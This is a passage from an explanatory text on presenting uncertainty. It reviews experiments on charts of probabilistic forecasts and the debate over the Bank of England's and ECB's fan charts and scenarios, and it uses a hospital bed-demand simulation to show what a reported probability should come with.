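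In 2015, Jessica Hullman, Paul Resnick and Eytan Adar compared animated outcomes with error bars and violin plots (density curves mirrored around an axis). People who saw the animation were much more accurate on questions about two or three quantities together, such as how often one exceeds another. On most questions about a single quantity, people did about equally well with all three displays. Animation would therefore add little to a chart of one hospital's demand, but it could help a health authority see how often two hospitals are full on the same day.

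Later experiments make it harder to name a best display. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) tested intervals, animations, density plots and dot plots, each with and without a line marking the average. Adding the line led people to discount the uncertainty slightly. The displays that gave the least biased estimates did not give the best decisions. *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (2023) put equivalent questions to about 600 people, framed as either judgements or decisions. Its first experiment was inconclusive. In the second, decisions were more accurate than judgements, contrary to earlier research. The effects were small, but both papers imply that an organisation should test a chart on the decision it is meant to support, as well as on whether people can read a number from it.

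The choice of quantity can matter as much as the choice of chart. Suppose a candidate is forecast to win 52% of a two-party vote, with a standard error of 2 points. The same forecast gives an 84% chance of winning, which sounds much more decisive. In experiments published in 2020, Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes found that showing people a candidate's chance of winning, instead of the expected share of the vote, made them more certain of the result, confused many of them and made them less likely to vote. The researchers also suggested that such forecasts may have affected turnout in the 2016 election, but their evidence for this was survey correlations, which are much weaker evidence than experiments.

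Telling the hospital's managers that demand exceeds 340 beds on 8% of days doesn't show them how bad those days are. They also need to see the average shortage on those days, which is 43 beds.

### The dispute over fan charts

The best-known fan charts are the Bank of England's, published in much the same form from February 1996. They showed bands of probability around the Bank's central forecasts of inflation and growth. The width of the bands came mostly from the forecast errors of the previous ten years, adjusted by the judgement of the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates.

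In April 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, published a review of the Bank of England's forecasting in which he advised the Bank to drop its fan charts. He wrote that the charts had "weak conceptual foundations", gave little information that the Bank could not convey more directly, and received little public attention. He recommended publishing alternative scenarios beside the central forecast and describing the remaining risks in words.

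Aikman and Barwell collected reactions from economists who follow the Bank in *The Bernanke Review*. Kate Barker, a former committee member, agreed that the fan charts had probably outlived their time. She recalled voting to widen them during the financial crisis and said it never seemed appropriate afterwards to declare the committee less uncertain. Very wide fans could also suggest to less informed readers that the Bank did not know what it was doing. Charles Goodhart, another former member, objected that choosing among a huge number of possible scenarios was even more ad hoc than the fan.

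Barwell objects that rate-setters should base policy on the probability-weighted average of all possible outcomes, which a few scenarios cannot locate. For example, the hospital's most likely demand is about 225 beds, but its average demand is 248. A manager told only "225, with risks on the upside" does not know whether to add 5 beds or 50.

Readers can also misunderstand risks described in words. The IPCC, for example, defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that readers took such terms to mean probabilities much closer to 50%, and that printing the numerical range next to each term helped.

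Aikman pointed out that anyone can later check a fan chart's coverage, but it is not clear how to do the same for scenarios. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025) ran such a check in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* and found that the Bank's fan charts were fairly well calibrated for inflation but less so for growth. A purely statistical method did better in some respects, especially at the extremes. These results weaken the claim that the charts had little to offer, but they also support Bernanke's complaint that too much judgement went into them. Better calibration would not answer the complaint that few people looked at the charts.

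The Bank followed much of the advice. In *Monetary Policy Press Conference*, Bailey (2025) presented detailed scenarios alongside the central projection. After the energy shock of 2026, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for April replaced the central forecast with Scenarios A, B and C. Inflation peaked at a little over 3.5% in A and B and at more than 6% in C.

In March 2026, the European Central Bank left the uncertainty bands off its growth chart. According to the ECB (2026), the usual calculation from past forecast errors would not have reliably shown how uncertain the outlook was. It kept a baseline, with inflation of 2.0% in 2027, and added an adverse scenario with 2.1% and a severe one with 4.8%, but gave neither a probability. The ECB's *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area, June 2026* (2026) added a milder scenario, again without probabilities.

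The ECB is right that a fan chart based on past errors from calmer years is too narrow after a shock. But that is a better argument for a wider fan with a clear warning than for showing no probabilities. A union negotiating a two-year wage deal would want to know whether 4.8% inflation had one chance in five or one in a hundred.

Taylor (2026), a member of the Bank's committee, makes a similar case in *Central reservations*. The Bank no longer draws the uncertainty, but it remains: "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there." Taylor adds that Scenario C's energy prices were at roughly the 95th percentile of what option markets implied at the time. A reader who treated the three scenarios on a chart as equally likely would have given something like C a one-in-three chance. The weights from scenario synthesis do not settle how likely each scenario is, because they are generally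 not probabilities.

The three lines also differed in both the size of the energy shock and its knock-on effects on wages and other prices. Three levels of each make nine combinations, and Taylor plotted them all. The size of the energy shock explained most of the difference between them in the first year, while wages and prices mattered more in the second and third. Nine lines give more information than three but are harder to read. Taylor suggests including some guidance on the scenarios' probabilities, and repeats Goodhart's warning that when the number of scenarios is odd, people may take the middle one for the central forecast.

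Barker noted that scenarios can separate uncertainties that a fan chart lumps together, and former committee members told Central Banking, in *BoE’s scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members*, that the approach suits highly uncertain times. But the benefits of either format are limited. One economist told Aikman and Barwell that the Bank's mistakes during the earlier rise in inflation came from its judgements about the economy, which would have driven its decisions however it presented the forecasts.

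The Bank has since partly reversed this change. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for July restored a central projection and set two scenarios beside it, but cautioned that together they do not "reflect the full distribution of risks". The committee judged that the risks were tilted towards higher inflation but did not say by how much. The *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November has the same structure, and its central projection has inflation reaching about 5% by the middle of 2027, well above the peaks in April's scenarios A and B. This revision shows why readers wanted probabilities in April, though a single revision cannot show what probabilities the Bank should have given.

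A fan chart can also include a few scenarios. The fan shows the probabilities, and each scenario drawn across it shows what could push the outcome into a particular band. The hospital could similarly plot its merged exceedance curve with the curve for a severe variant, and label the second curve with that variant's 20% chance.

### What should accompany a percentage

A manager who hears that there is an 8% chance of needing more than 340 beds also needs to know what went into the figure. The minimum fits into a small table:

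| What to state | For the hospital's 8% |
|---|---|
| What the runs sampled | Daily admissions (median 40) and length of stay (median 6 days), drawn independently from lognormal distributions |
| What stayed fixed | Both medians. If the true median stay is 5.4 or 6.6 days, the chance is 3.5% or 16% |
| What the model left out | New variants, low vaccination and ward closures. A severe variant would raise the chance to 37% |
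| Sampling error | About 0.3 percentage points with 10,000 runs |
| The figure to quote | "About 8%" |

The analyst should never report sampling error alone, because it is by far the smallest of these uncertainties. The analyst should also say what the 8% is a share of. In the two-loop simulation it is an average over winters, and a typical winter has fewer than half as many such days as that average.

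Such notes can change what people decide. According to *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026), earlier research suggests that people choose more cautiously when a display combines a probability distribution with a statement of how confident the experts are. That caution may be justified, since doubt about a model can be a good reason for it. But a "low confidence" label alone leaves managers to guess how many extra beds it justifies. The 3.5% and 16% in the table give them figures to help them judge this.

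Most of the table follows the EPA's 1997 principles. In them, the EPA asks analysts to describe the model and its limits, document each input distribution, discuss dependence between inputs and check that the results are numerically stable. It also recommends reporting in tiers, with a short account for most readers and the technical detail for reviewers. The EPA still keeps the principles among its risk-assessment guidance and refers to them in its 2014 white paper on probabilistic methods. The principles also include a suggestion to draw the density curve and the cumulative curve one above the other and mark the average on both. Marking the average now looks doubtful, because the 2020 experiments found that it leads people to pay slightly less attention to the uncertainty.

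The number of digits should reflect the largest known error, not the sampling error. The Huffington Post gave Clinton a 98.0% chance of winning. Its ten million simulations were enough to make the last digit stable, but the model allowed too little for shared polling errors, so even the first digit was wrong. For the hospital, "8.18%" would be false precision, and "about one day in twelve" gives the managers all the precision they can use.

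Differences between options can be worth reporting to more digits than the totals, because errors that the options share largely cancel. A wrong estimate of the median stay would change the expected costs of 284 and 300 beds by far more than the 2 units between them, but the managers can still conclude from that small difference that they can choose between the two on other grounds.

The probabilities of rare events should be shown with fewer digits. The chance of needing more than 608 beds is 0.01% with one plausible distribution of admissions and 0.57% with another, so it should be shown as "less than 1%". Rounding it to 0% would be worse than printing too many digits, because readers would think that such a day cannot happen.
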